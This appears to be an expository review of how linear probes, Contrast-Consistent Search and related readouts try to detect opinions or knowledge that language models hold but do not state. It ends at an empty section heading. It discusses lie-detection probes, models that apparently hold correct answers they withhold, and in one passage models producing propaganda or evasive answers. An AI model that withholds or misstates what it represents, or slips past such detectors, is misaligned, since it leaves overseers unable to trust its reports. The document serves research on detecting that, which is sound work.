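# Detecting Undisclosed Opinions in Language Models with Linear Probes and Related Readouts

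## What a withheld opinion is and how a linear probe works

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude often decline to take sides. A user who asks whether a city should cap rents or give poorer tenants housing vouchers will usually get the case for each policy and no verdict. The model may have no preference, or it may have one that would show in its marks if someone asked it to grade two equally good essays, one for each policy.

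Researchers have tried to answer such questions by looking inside. While a language model processes text it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states or activations, and every word of its reply comes out of them. A linear probe is a small statistical model, usually just a weighted sum, that predicts some property from those numbers. Computational linguists used probes early on to find out whether neural networks encode things like parts of speech. Later researchers fitted them to the truth of statements, political leaning, preference and deception. (Other methods also turn hidden states into a statement about what they encode; the general word for all of them is "readout".)

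When a probe succeeds, the hidden states contain information that correlates with the label, but it is hard to tell what that information is. It could be the model's own stance, or it could just as well be the topic, a word that tends to appear on one side of the debate, someone else's view, the character the model is playing, or an upcoming refusal.

### What developers ask of their models

Much of the reticence is deliberate. OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The revision dropped most detailed guidance on style but kept objectivity as one of the firmer defaults, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular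 perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi quotes one of the new examples, in which a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on deference to government agencies. The good answer reports what supporters and critics say about the decision. The bad one blames the court's conservative majority for making the agencies' work harder. thezvi complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and give little help in hard cases, and this one fits the complaint. It deals with slanting news to suit the reader, which is a different problem from how to answer a user who asks directly which housing policy the model favours.

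Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the corresponding document for Claude, says that by default Claude should "generally avoid offering unsolicited political opinions", as most professionals who deal with the public do, and should lean towards balanced information on political questions. Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can turn off the default of balance, for instance on a site for debate practice. Claude can decline to share an opinion, for example by saying "I'd rather not say which I favour", and still be honest, but giving deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy violates the honesty norms.

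Anthropic also separates sincere assertions from performative ones, which both parties know are not the speaker's own view. If a user asks Claude for a persuasive essay in favour of rent caps, the essay is performative and is no evidence that Claude favours them. Likewise, a perspective that an OpenAI model adopts at a user's request is no evidence of the model's own opinion.

Neither company claims that its models always behave as its documents describe. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI said that current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. Anthropic also says that it trains Claude to be politically even-handed and tests this with thousands of prompts across hundreds of political stances. Such training could have removed a leaning or only the habit of stating it, and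 the documents don't show which. Anthropic does write of Claude's "opinions" as something Claude might decline to reveal, but that wording is part of an instruction, not a finding about what the model contains.

### Content, attribution and disposition

The word "opinion" is too broad for what a probe might find. When a model processes the sentence "The tenants' union wants the city to cap rents," its hidden states may encode the *content* of the union's opinion, which is that the city should cap rents. Any model that can summarise the sentence has to keep track of that content.

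The hidden states may also encode an *attribution*, the fact that the union holds this opinion. A model needs attributions to predict what the union's spokesman will say next, and it needs them equally for landlords, senators, characters in novels and the user in the chat. Internet text is full of people's opinions, so a model has to track who believes what to predict it well.

The model may also have its own *disposition* to act on the opinion. A model disposed to favour rent caps would tend to give the pro-cap essay the higher mark, include a cap in the housing plan it drafts for a mayor, or find more faults in a study that counts against caps.

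A withheld opinion is a stance that a model does not state in its direct answers but that would show in its other choices and judgements. The definition requires an effect on behaviour, but not inner experience or a settled view on whether machines have beliefs. If the essay marks, the mayor's plan and the criticism of studies favour neither side, then the model has no withheld opinion on rents, even if a probe cleanly separates pro-cap from anti-cap text in its hidden states. A looser definition could also count a stance that affects nothing the model does, but it is hard to see what experiment could distinguish such a stance from mere content or attribution.

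A chat model portrays a character, or persona, which by default is a helpful assistant. Given a different instruction at the top of the conversation, the same network will portray a landlord or a socialist pamphleteer, and the essay marks may shift accordingly. A claim about a withheld opinion is therefore about the disposition of a model in a stated role, usually the default one.

### Hidden states, layers and token positions

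A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector, using information from that token and the tokens before it. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small, publicly downloadable model from Alibaba, has 36 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so an experimenter can choose from 1,800 hidden states for a 50-token prompt.

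The choice of token matters because information flows only forward through the text, so the hidden state at the word "rents" cannot reflect anything that comes after it. Many experimenters use the last token of the prompt, where the hidden state can reflect the whole question, while others average over all the tokens. Experimenters usually try every layer and report the best result, which slightly overstates the result unless they pick the layer on one set of examples and test on another.

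When a model declines to give an opinion, a probe on the last token of the prompt may pick up the push towards refusal instead of any stance on the question. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, measured how strongly each layer of Qwen3-8B pushed towards a refusal at that token and at the first token of the reply. The two profiles overlapped closely, so the push towards refusal is already there before the model has produced a word.

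### Three ways to find a direction

Suppose an experimenter has a set of hidden states, each labeled 1 if the corresponding statement agrees with some policy and 0 if it disagrees. Let *h* be a hidden state and *w* a list of weights, one for each coordinate of *h*. The product *w·h* is the sum of the coordinates of *h*, each multiplied by its weight. Because *w* is a vector in the same space as the hidden states, people call it a direction, and *w·h* is the score of *h* along that direction.

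A logistic probe turns the score into a probability, with *b* as a constant that shifts the cut-off:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

The computer looks for the *w* and *b* that minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

where *y* is the label and the sum runs over the training examples. The sum grows when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label. The last term penalises large weights, and the experimenter sets its strength, λ.

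Ridge regression suits labels that come in degrees, such as a politician's place on a scale from left to right or the share of trials in which a model picks one option. It predicts *w·h + b* directly and minimises the squared error plus the same penalty:

Σ (y − w·h − b)² + λ‖w‖²

If we subtract the averages from the data, the exact solution is w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy, where the rows of *H* are the hidden states, *y* is now the whole column of labels and *I* is the identity matrix.

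The difference of means is simpler still. The experimenter averages the hidden states of the "agree" examples, averages those of the "disagree" examples, and subtracts:

w = μ(agree) − μ(disagree)

The natural threshold is the score of the point halfway between the two averages, so there is nothing to tune. But the direction reflects every average difference between the two groups, including differences the experimenter did not mean to measure.

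The logistic and ridge formulas include a penalty because hidden states have so many coordinates. If there are 4,096 coordinates and at most 4,097 examples in general position, some flat boundary will separate the examples perfectly under *any* assignment of labels, including a random one. Accuracy on the training examples is therefore almost meaningless, so experimenters score a probe on examples held out of training.

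Researchers usually evaluate probes by accuracy, AUROC or correlation. Accuracy is the share of examples that fall on the correct side of the threshold. It needs to be compared with the accuracy of a trivial rule, because if 80% of the statements are labelled "agree", a probe that always outputs "agree" is 80% accurate. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen "agree" example scores higher than a randomly chosen "disagree" example. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering, and it does not depend on the threshold. Correlation, used for graded labels, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the relationship between scores and labels is to a straight line. A probe can have a high correlation and still get every absolute value wrong, for instance by placing everybody twenty points too far to the left.

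Training a probe requires labels, and a withheld opinion has none because the model won't state it. An experimenter has to train the probe on something else, such as true and false sentences, other people's opinions, or choices the model makes openly, and then apply it to the questions the model declines to answer. Applying a probe to a topic, prompt or model it wasn't trained on is called transfer, and it can fail in many ways.

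### A probe that finds the topic instead

For example, suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first encodes topic, with 4 for rents and 0 for parking, and the second encodes stance, with 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement. If the experimenter has collected only agreeing statements about rents and only disagreeing statements about parking, the "agree" examples average (4, 1) and the "disagree" examples average (0, −1).

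The difference of means is (4, 2). The point halfway between the means is (2, 0), and its score, 4×2 + 2×0 = 8, is the threshold. The probe correctly classifies every new statement of the same two kinds. The next step is to test it on all four combinations.

| Statement | Hidden state | Score | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees, about rents | (4, 1) | 18 | agree |
| Disagrees, about rents | (4, −1) | 14 | agree (wrong) |
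| Agrees, about parking | (0, 1) | 2 | disagree (wrong) |
| Disagrees, about parking | (0, −1) | −2 | disagree |

A disagreeing statement about rents scores 14, well above the threshold of 8, so the probe classes it as agreement. Accuracy over the four statements is 50%, the same as chance. The AUROC is still 0.75, because the agreeing statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of an agreeing and a disagreeing statement. The scores correlate at about 0.24 with stance and 0.97 with topic, so the probe mostly measures topic. A reader who saw only the AUROC might mistake it for a decent but noisy measure of opinion.

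A logistic or ridge probe would do no better on this training set, because nothing in the data favours the stance coordinate over the topic coordinate, and topic gives the wider gap between the groups. The experimenter can fix this by collecting equal numbers of agreeing and disagreeing statements on each topic. The averages then become (2, 1) and (2, −1), the direction becomes (0, 2), the threshold becomes 0, and the probe classifies all four statements correctly.

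In this example, topic is a confound, a property that varies with the label, so a probe can succeed by detecting topic instead of the property the experimenter cares about. The confound is easy to spot with two labelled coordinates, but a real model's coordinates don't come with labels, and experimenters can balance only the confounds they have thought of.

### Control tasks

A probe may also succeed because it has memorised the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They used probes that predict each word's part of speech from its hidden state in ELMo, a language model from 2018. For comparison, they created a control task in which every distinct word received a random tag and kept it in every sentence, so "dog" might always carry tag 12. ELMo cannot have learned these tags in training because they did not exist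 then, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two accuracies selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe got about 97% of the real tags right and about 71% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network used as a probe also got about 97% of the real tags right, but it got about 93% of the random ones, so its selectivity was under 5 points. Because the network can learn meaningless tags nearly as well as real ones, its accuracy on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo. This is one reason researchers prefer linear probes to more powerful ones.

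Linear probes can also fit meaningless labels, as their use of 4,096 coordinates suggests. Frank reports that probes for politically sensitive prompts reach 100% accuracy, and so do probes trained on shuffled labels, until both are tested on a category of prompts absent from their training.

Control tasks detect memorising but not confounds. The probe with two coordinates can memorise hardly anything, so if an experimenter gave random labels to a hundred statements, it would get only a little over half of them right. Its selectivity would look excellent even though it was still responding to rents rather than agreement. High selectivity rules out memorising as the explanation for a probe's success, but it doesn't show that the probe measures what its maker intended.

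### Decodable information and information the model uses

Even without confounds, a successful probe shows only that information is decodable, meaning that the probe can predict it from the model's hidden states. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2022) stresses that this is a correlation and that the model may not use the information when it produces its output.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that the models encoded linguistic properties the task did not need. In tests with artificial data, probes recovered some properties well above chance even when the experimenters had added them to the data as random noise.

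A companion study that Frank summarises provides a case closer to politics. Human reviewers checked 128 Chinese-language answers from four models. Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94% of cases, while GLM-4-9B answered accurately in 88% and refused in 12%. Phi-4-mini was evasive in 59%. DeepSeek-R1 produced propaganda in 78% and was evasive in 41%, since an answer could receive both labels. In all four models, a linear probe could distinguish politically sensitive prompts from ordinary ones, with 93.8% to 99.0% accuracy on categories left out of its training. Knowing that a model represents a prompt as sensitive is therefore not enough to predict whether it will produce propaganda, evade the question or answer it. Similarly, it seems unwise to assume that a decodable opinion predicts what a model will do with it.

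Steering is an intervention that tests whether a direction affects what the model does. An experimenter adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden states while the model generates text, replacing *h* with *h + αw*, and checks whether the behaviour changes. If adding the "agree with rent caps" direction makes the model recommend caps, then that direction can influence the output, which a probe's accuracy alone could not establish.

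Steering is still only a partial answer, because it doesn't measure what the model prefers without intervention. Suppose that adding the direction makes the model praise rent caps and subtracting it makes the model praise vouchers. A model with a hidden preference for caps, one with a hidden preference for vouchers and one with no preference would all respond this way. An opinion that appears only under steering may have been created by the steering itself.

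Experimenters often need a large multiple α to get a visible effect, but a large α can push hidden states well outside the range that ordinary text produces, where the model's behaviour may be a poor guide to how it normally works. Confounds in the direction also affect the result. In the example with two coordinates, adding (4, 2) moves a hidden state twice as far along topic as along stance, so the model might start recommending rent caps simply because it has started talking about rents.

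A model may use the information even if steering fails, because it can carry the same information along several directions at once. If the experimenter changes only one of them, later layers may still get the information from the others.

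## Probes trained without labels, and the case of Alice's opinion

A withheld opinion comes with no labels, so one option is to train a probe without them. If a model has a view on rent caps, its hidden states for "The city should cap rents" and "The city should not cap rents" should differ as those for a belief and its denial do. An experimenter could search for a direction that captures this difference without knowing which sentence the model favours.

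Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a method called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They designed it to recover the right answers to factual questions from a model's hidden states, even when the model produces false text, for instance because it imitates common human mistakes.

### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

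The experimenter starts with a set of yes-no questions and writes two texts for each, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). The model processes both, and the experimenter records the hidden state at the last token of each.

The two hidden states differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. Only the second difference is of interest. To remove the first, the experimenter subtracts the average "Yes" hidden state from each "Yes" hidden state, and does the same for the "No" group. After this step, called normalisation, the two groups no longer form separate clusters.

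The experimenter fits an ordinary logistic probe to the adjusted hidden states, and its output *p* is the probability that the text is true. The computer chooses the weights that minimise the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises low confidence. It is small only if at least one probability is close to 0. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0 + 0.01, and one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0 + 0.25. One that gives 0.9 and 0.8, which classifies both answers as true, has a loss of 0.49 + 0.64.

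To answer a new question, the experimenter averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and checks whether the result is above 0.5. Swapping the two probabilities in every pair leaves the CCS loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine whether "above 0.5" means yes or no. Burns and colleagues chose whichever meaning gave the higher accuracy, so they needed the correct answers, and the accuracy they report could not fall below 50%. They also suggest that statements joined by "and" could in principle show which meaning is right without labels.

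### What it recovered

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. They left one model out of the averages because its training had covered nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after their outputs were adjusted so that each answer was equally frequent. A logistic probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. CCS was therefore modestly more accurate than asking and much less accurate than the labelled probe.

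One of their tests comes closer to the problem of withheld answers. They began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions to try to make the models keep answering wrongly. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's direct accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA seemed to hold correct answers that it did not give. However, a prefix of *correct* answers had a similar effect on the models, so Burns and colleagues allow that the prefix may have lowered accuracy just by being unusual. CCS also held up only on the hidden states of UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the question. On those of the decoder, which produces the answer, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

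"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" did not test CCS on models that lie, and it left questions without clear-cut answers to future work. Whether a city should cap rents is one such question.

### Why other features fit the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can have the consistency that CCS searches for. Burns and colleagues had expected few features of a language model other than truth to have it.

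A probe can achieve the lowest possible loss by tracking only an arbitrary property of the question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. Such a probe outputs 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text when the number is even, and the reverse when it is odd. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero.

A second theorem starts from a probe that has already learned something, perhaps truth. Pick any questions you like and replace *p* with 1 − *p* for both texts in those pairs. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.1 and 0.9, and the loss does not change. For every probe there is therefore another with the same loss that sorts the questions in any way one chooses. (The proof needs a small correction to the second term of the loss, which as Burns and colleagues wrote it rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Farquhar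 and colleagues also used the corrected version in their experiments.)

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that CCS will find them. A linear probe can use only a weighted sum of the hidden state, and a model may well not represent whether a question has an even number of letters. The probe that training finds depends largely on which feature is most prominent in the hidden states. Normalisation removes the most prominent difference within the pairs, the "Yes" or "No" ending, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent difference need not reflect knowledge.

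Burns and colleagues' own results suggest that the consistency requirement adds little accuracy. They also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, on the differences between the two hidden states in each pair. PCA has no consistency requirement, and it was 70.1% accurate, compared with 71.2% for CCS.

### Alice

Farquhar and colleagues then planted rival features in the prompts to see which features CCS would detect. They used Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They trained each CCS probe 50 times from different random starting weights and compared CCS with PCA and k-means, a standard clustering method.

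In the first experiment, each prompt contained a film review and the word "positive" or "negative", followed by "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. On Chinchilla, CCS classified the reviews well without the extra word, but adding it reduced accuracy to 50%. In many of the 50 runs, the probe distinguished Banana from Shed with 100% accuracy.

The second experiment replaced "Banana" with something that real prompts do contain, a person's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After the review, the prompt stated either that Alice thinks it is positive or that she thinks it is negative, chosen at random. It then ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". On Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. A single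 mention of her opinion was enough for Chinchilla and T5-11B. T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant, and the experimenters used five mentions to get a clear effect.

The hidden states still contained the sentiment of the review. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted them, they saw two large clusters, one for each of Alice's opinions, and within each cluster the reviews separated by sentiment. They report that a logistic probe trained with labels worked well throughout, but they tested it on its training examples, so this is weak evidence.

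The probe may have found the model's representation of what Alice believes, but this isn't certain. A direction that encoded only "Alice thinks it is positive" would give both texts in a pair the same score, which the loss penalises. The probe therefore needs a feature that differs between the two texts, and the simplest candidate is whether the last word matches the word Alice used. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this word-matching explanation fits their results equally well. Under either explanation, the probe did not find the model's own judgement of the review.

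Matching words can't explain the third experiment, in which Alice only implies her view. The task was to pick the topic of a short text from two choices. The prompt began with three worked examples in which Alice correctly identifies an album but gives wrong answers about companies, along with an explanation that she is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "Company". Then came a fourth text on which Alice had not yet given an opinion. In half of the prompts, this text was about a company.

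On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave the anti-capitalist Alice's wrong answer about companies while doing well on the other thirteen topics. The rest gave the right answer. Every run used the same data and loss, so only the random starting weights determined whether a probe tracked the topic or Alice's answer. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right topic, as did all the methods on T5-FLAN-XXL. On T5-11B, the CCS probe was about 60% accurate on the other topics and much better on companies, whether or not the prompt included Alice's politics. Farquhar and colleagues think this probe had mostly learned to detect whether a text was about a company, which would be another case of the topic confound.

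Even here, the probe may not have detected Alice's belief. Each text ended with "Alice says" and one of the two choices. After the three examples, a model should predict that Alice will be wrong about companies, so the probe may have detected which ending the model gave a higher probability.

Newer probes can also fail when a model is playing a character. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested eight lie-detection probes from earlier work, and many failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers were given under the same persona prompt.

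### Negated sentences

Probes sometimes fail even when the text has no fictional characters. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested probes by adding the word "not" to statements.

Levinstein and Herrmann first tested labelled probes, using a type of small neural network that Azaria and Mitchell had introduced. They trained the probes on LLaMA 30B's hidden states for statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. At the model's last layer, the probe was 82.6% accurate on scientific facts, a subject absent from its training. On negated versions of those facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy was 40.8% at the last layer and 37.3% at the two other layers they tried. They then added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to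 between 52.6% and 60.1%.

They also trained CCS on sentences paired with their negations. The linear probes achieved near-perfect losses of 0.002 to 0.004 but were only 53% to 56% accurate. When they replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, it learned at two of the three layers to detect which sentence contained the negation, even though they had normalised the hidden states. Their setup differed from the original work, in which Burns and colleagues mostly used longer prompts with contrasting answers at the end. But CCS had also been only 61.7% accurate on GPT-J, the only model in the original study with LLaMA's general design.

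Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that better normalisation would solve the problem, because "true and commonly believed" passes the consistency test just as "true" does. The probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, equals 1, and the same holds for any other property. Requiring the probe to obey the other laws of probability would exclude some candidates, but many would remain. Labels have a similar weakness, because people can label only sentences whose truth they are sure of, and those tend to be widely believed and to appear in textbooks.

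Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether language models have beliefs. An investor who cares only about returns still needs beliefs about companies, and a model that only predicts the next token may likewise predict better if it keeps track of what is true. Whether models do this is an empirical question. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) later proposed four criteria for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Of these, CCS tests only part of coherence.

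### A more stable probe and a causal test

Some of the trouble with CCS lies in its training, and this part is easier to fix. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that CCS often failed to reach a good solution and that its direction varied considerably from layer to layer. They proposed a variant, Contrast Consistent Reflection (CCR), which chooses the direction θ, a vector of length 1, that minimises the average of

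‖x⁺ − (I − 2θθᵀ)x⁻‖²

where x⁺ and x⁻ now stand for the hidden states themselves. Multiplying x⁻ by the matrix in brackets reflects it in a flat mirror at right angles to θ, so the loss is small when the two hidden states are mirror images. The solution that gives 0.5 to everything is no longer available, because it would put both hidden states on the mirror, and two different points on a mirror aren't reflections of each other. CCR performed about as well as CCS and trained more reliably.

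Schouten and colleagues tested whether such directions respond to evidence as a judgement of truth should. They placed premises such as "December is during the winter for New York" before statements such as "In New York, days are shortest in December". Relevant premises generally moved the probes' outputs in the right direction, but strings of random characters also moved them. For the most accurate CCR probe trained without premises on Llama2-7B, a scrambled premise had 1.04 times the effect of a relevant one, and an unrelated premise had 1.22 times. Training with premises reduced these ratios to 0.56 and 0.67.

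In a causal test on Llama2-13B, Schouten and colleagues moved the hidden states of a premise along the direction towards "false". The probability of statements that followed from the premise then fell, by about ten percentage points at most, and the probability of statements that contradicted it rose. The direction therefore affects how the model processes later sentences. But they used the same direction to intervene and to measure the result, so the test does not show whether the model's answers would change.

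They conclude that the coherence they found is too limited to justify attributing beliefs to models based on current probes. They also found no layer where a probe was both accurate and unaffected by premises, which suggests that models don't store beliefs from before the conversation separately from what the conversation asserts. This makes it harder to identify a model's own opinion. If a user opens by praising rent caps, the probe's output may change, and there may be no separate direction that preserves the model's original view.

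### Harmful and safe statements

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, extended CCS from factual statements to statements closer to opinions. They wrote pairs of a harmful and a safe statement, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". One dataset mixed such reworded pairs with pairs that differed only by a negation, and another contained only negation pairs. Adding "Yes" or "No" to each statement gives four texts per pair. A CCS probe assigns each text a probability, written s⁺ and s⁻ for the safe statement and u⁺ and u⁻ for the harmful one.

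Their method, Polarity-Aware CCS, adds two metrics to ordinary accuracy. The Contradiction Index is s⁺u⁺ + s⁻u⁻, which is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Polar Consistency is

½[(s⁺ − u⁻)² + (s⁻ − u⁺)²] × sign(s⁺ − u⁺) × sign(u⁻ − s⁻)

which is close to 0 when accepting one statement goes with rejecting the other to the same degree, and negative when the "Yes" and "No" endings favour different statements. The first two rows below are illustrations from Sadiekh and colleagues, and the third applies their formulas to a probe that has learned nothing.

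| Probe's outputs | s⁺ | s⁻ | u⁺ | u⁻ | Polar Consistency | Contradiction Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Favour the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Favour neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first two rows have nearly the same metrics, so the metrics measure how clearly a probe separates the two statements, not which one it scores higher.

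Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. The probe separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of layers in models with at least 2 billion parameters, and in 1.6% of layers in smaller models. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed Polar Consistency by 0.274 and the Contradiction Index by 0.322 on average, whereas switching between negated and reworded pairs changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. "Not" was about equally common in harmful and safe statements, so the probes seem to respond to its meaning in the sentence. Models trained to follow instructions also had higher accuracy and a lower Contradiction Index. However, the median Contradiction Index associated with 75% accuracy in the larger models was 0.41, close to the 0.5 that a probe would score if it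 had learned nothing.

Sadiekh and colleagues interpret these results as evidence about what models believe. A simpler explanation is that the models recognise which statements most people would call hateful. Several of the models had extra training for detecting hate speech, which requires distinguishing hateful statements from harmless ones. The "ttt" control doesn't distinguish a model that recognises a prejudice from one that shares it.

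### From facts to stances

Farquhar and colleagues could tell that their probes had gone wrong because they knew whether each review was positive. There are no such labels for the model's opinion on rent caps, so a probe that had picked up Alice's opinion would look the same as one that had picked up the model's. Without labels, the sign of the probe's output is also undetermined. CCS might separate rent caps and free parking from housing vouchers and road tolls without showing which group the model favours.

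The confidence term also biases CCS against finding that a model has no preference. If a model has no preference between caps and vouchers, the right outputs are 0.5 and 0.5, which have a loss of 0.25. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of only 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards them. Levinstein and Herrmann make this point about degrees of belief, but the problem is worse for opinions, because "no preference" is a likely answer.

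The consistency test excludes directions that score the "Yes" and "No" texts alike, such as one that encodes only the topic. But the tenants' union, the landlords and the user can all have consistent views on rents, and a direction for any of these views would pass. Farquhar and colleagues expect the same problem with stricter consistency conditions, because an accurate simulation of someone's beliefs will be about as consistent as the beliefs themselves.

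Burns has suggested that a model may contain so few truth-like features that researchers could list them and pick out the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because a model that tracks who believes what is likely to have such features for political groups, cultures, famous people and many others. Other researchers have trained labelled probes on the views of politicians and groups. When the target is knowledge, researchers could shorten the list by checking it against known facts, but those facts can't distinguish the model's stance on rents from the tenants' union's. An experimenter with a candidate direction could still use the Alice test, by adding "Alice thinks the city should cap rents" to the prompt. If the probe's output flips while the marks the model gives to pro-cap and pro-voucher essays stay the same, the direction probably doesn't represent the model's own view.

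## A preference probe applied to comparisons the model declines to make

A model that won't compare Africans with Europeans will usually still say whether "happy" is more positive than "sad". In *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a probe on harmless comparisons like the second and applied it to ones that models decline to make. The probe is trained with labels and its output has a definite sign, so this early attempt to read a withheld preference avoids two problems with CCS. The thirteen models it covered are now outdated, but the difficulties in interpreting the results have little to do with the models' age.

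### The Bradley-Terry probe

The prompt told the model not to be prejudiced, asked a question such as "Which is more positive: sad or happy?" and requested a one-phrase reply. Tang and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the last token of each of the two words or phrases. If these hidden states are *h_a* and *h_b*, and P is the probability that the model prefers *a* to *b*, the probe is

log[P / (1 − P)] = θ·(h_a − h_b)

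where θ is the direction to learn. Bradley and Terry proposed this way of modelling paired comparisons in 1952. Each word gets a score, θ·h, and only the difference between the two scores matters. If "happy" scored 1.5 and "sad" scored −0.5, the difference would be 2 and P would be 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88.

This is an ordinary logistic probe applied to the difference between two hidden states, with no constant term. Without the constant, swapping the two hidden states turns P into 1 − P, as it should. The subtraction also removes whatever the two hidden states have in common, such as the fact that "Italy" and "Ethiopia" are both names of countries, so the probe is less vulnerable to the topic confound than one trained on single statements.

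Tang and colleagues built three training sets:

- 50 moral actions, such as helping, and 50 immoral ones, such as stealing
- 150 positive and 150 negative emotions
- 500 pairs of whole numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, with the larger number counting as more positive

They held back a fifth of each set for testing. The labels were each model's own answers for the seven models that answered coherently (Mistral 7B and the LLaMA 2 and CodeLLaMA families), and came from people for the other six. They avoided a broader list of good and bad words because a probe trained on "reform" as a good word might favour "reformationist" religious groups for that reason alone.

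### Results on harmless pairs

For comparison, Tang and colleagues used the word embedding association test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, devised for an older technology. A word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in. Given a word *w*, a set A of pleasant words and a set B of unpleasant ones, WEAT computes

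s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. To compare flowers with insects, an experimenter adds up *s* for the flower words and subtracts the total for the insect words. WEAT requires no training, but it has trouble with numbers. Six is greater than one and less than a hundred, so it doesn't belong in either A or B.

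Averaged over layers, the Bradley-Terry probe had the best accuracy in 35 of 39 combinations of model and training set, including five ties. It beat WEAT by 4.4 percentage points overall and by 7.9 points on numbers. Layers between 30% and 60% of the way through the models worked best, with a mean accuracy of 95% compared with 84% in the other layers, so Tang and colleagues used the middle layer from then on. When they trained the probe on one harmless set and tested it on another, accuracy reached 93%, compared with 91% for WEAT.

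The transfer result suggests that the models have a fairly general direction for "more positive". It doesn't show that this direction represents the models' preferences, because nearly everyone would give the same answers to the harmless questions. A probe that tracked which words people usually treat as positive would do just as well. Using the models' own answers as labels hardly helps, since those answers match the usual ones for words like "happy" and "sad". Distinguishing the models' preferences from common usage would require harmless pairs on which the models' answers differ from the usual ones.

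The choice of tokens also affects what the probe can measure. When the model processes "Italy" in "Which is more positive: Italy or Ethiopia?", it hasn't yet processed "Ethiopia". The probe is therefore better suited to measuring how positive each word seems in context than the outcome of a comparison. An advantage of probing at these words is that they come before the end of the prompt, where a probe is most likely to pick up an upcoming refusal.

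### Results on the declined comparisons

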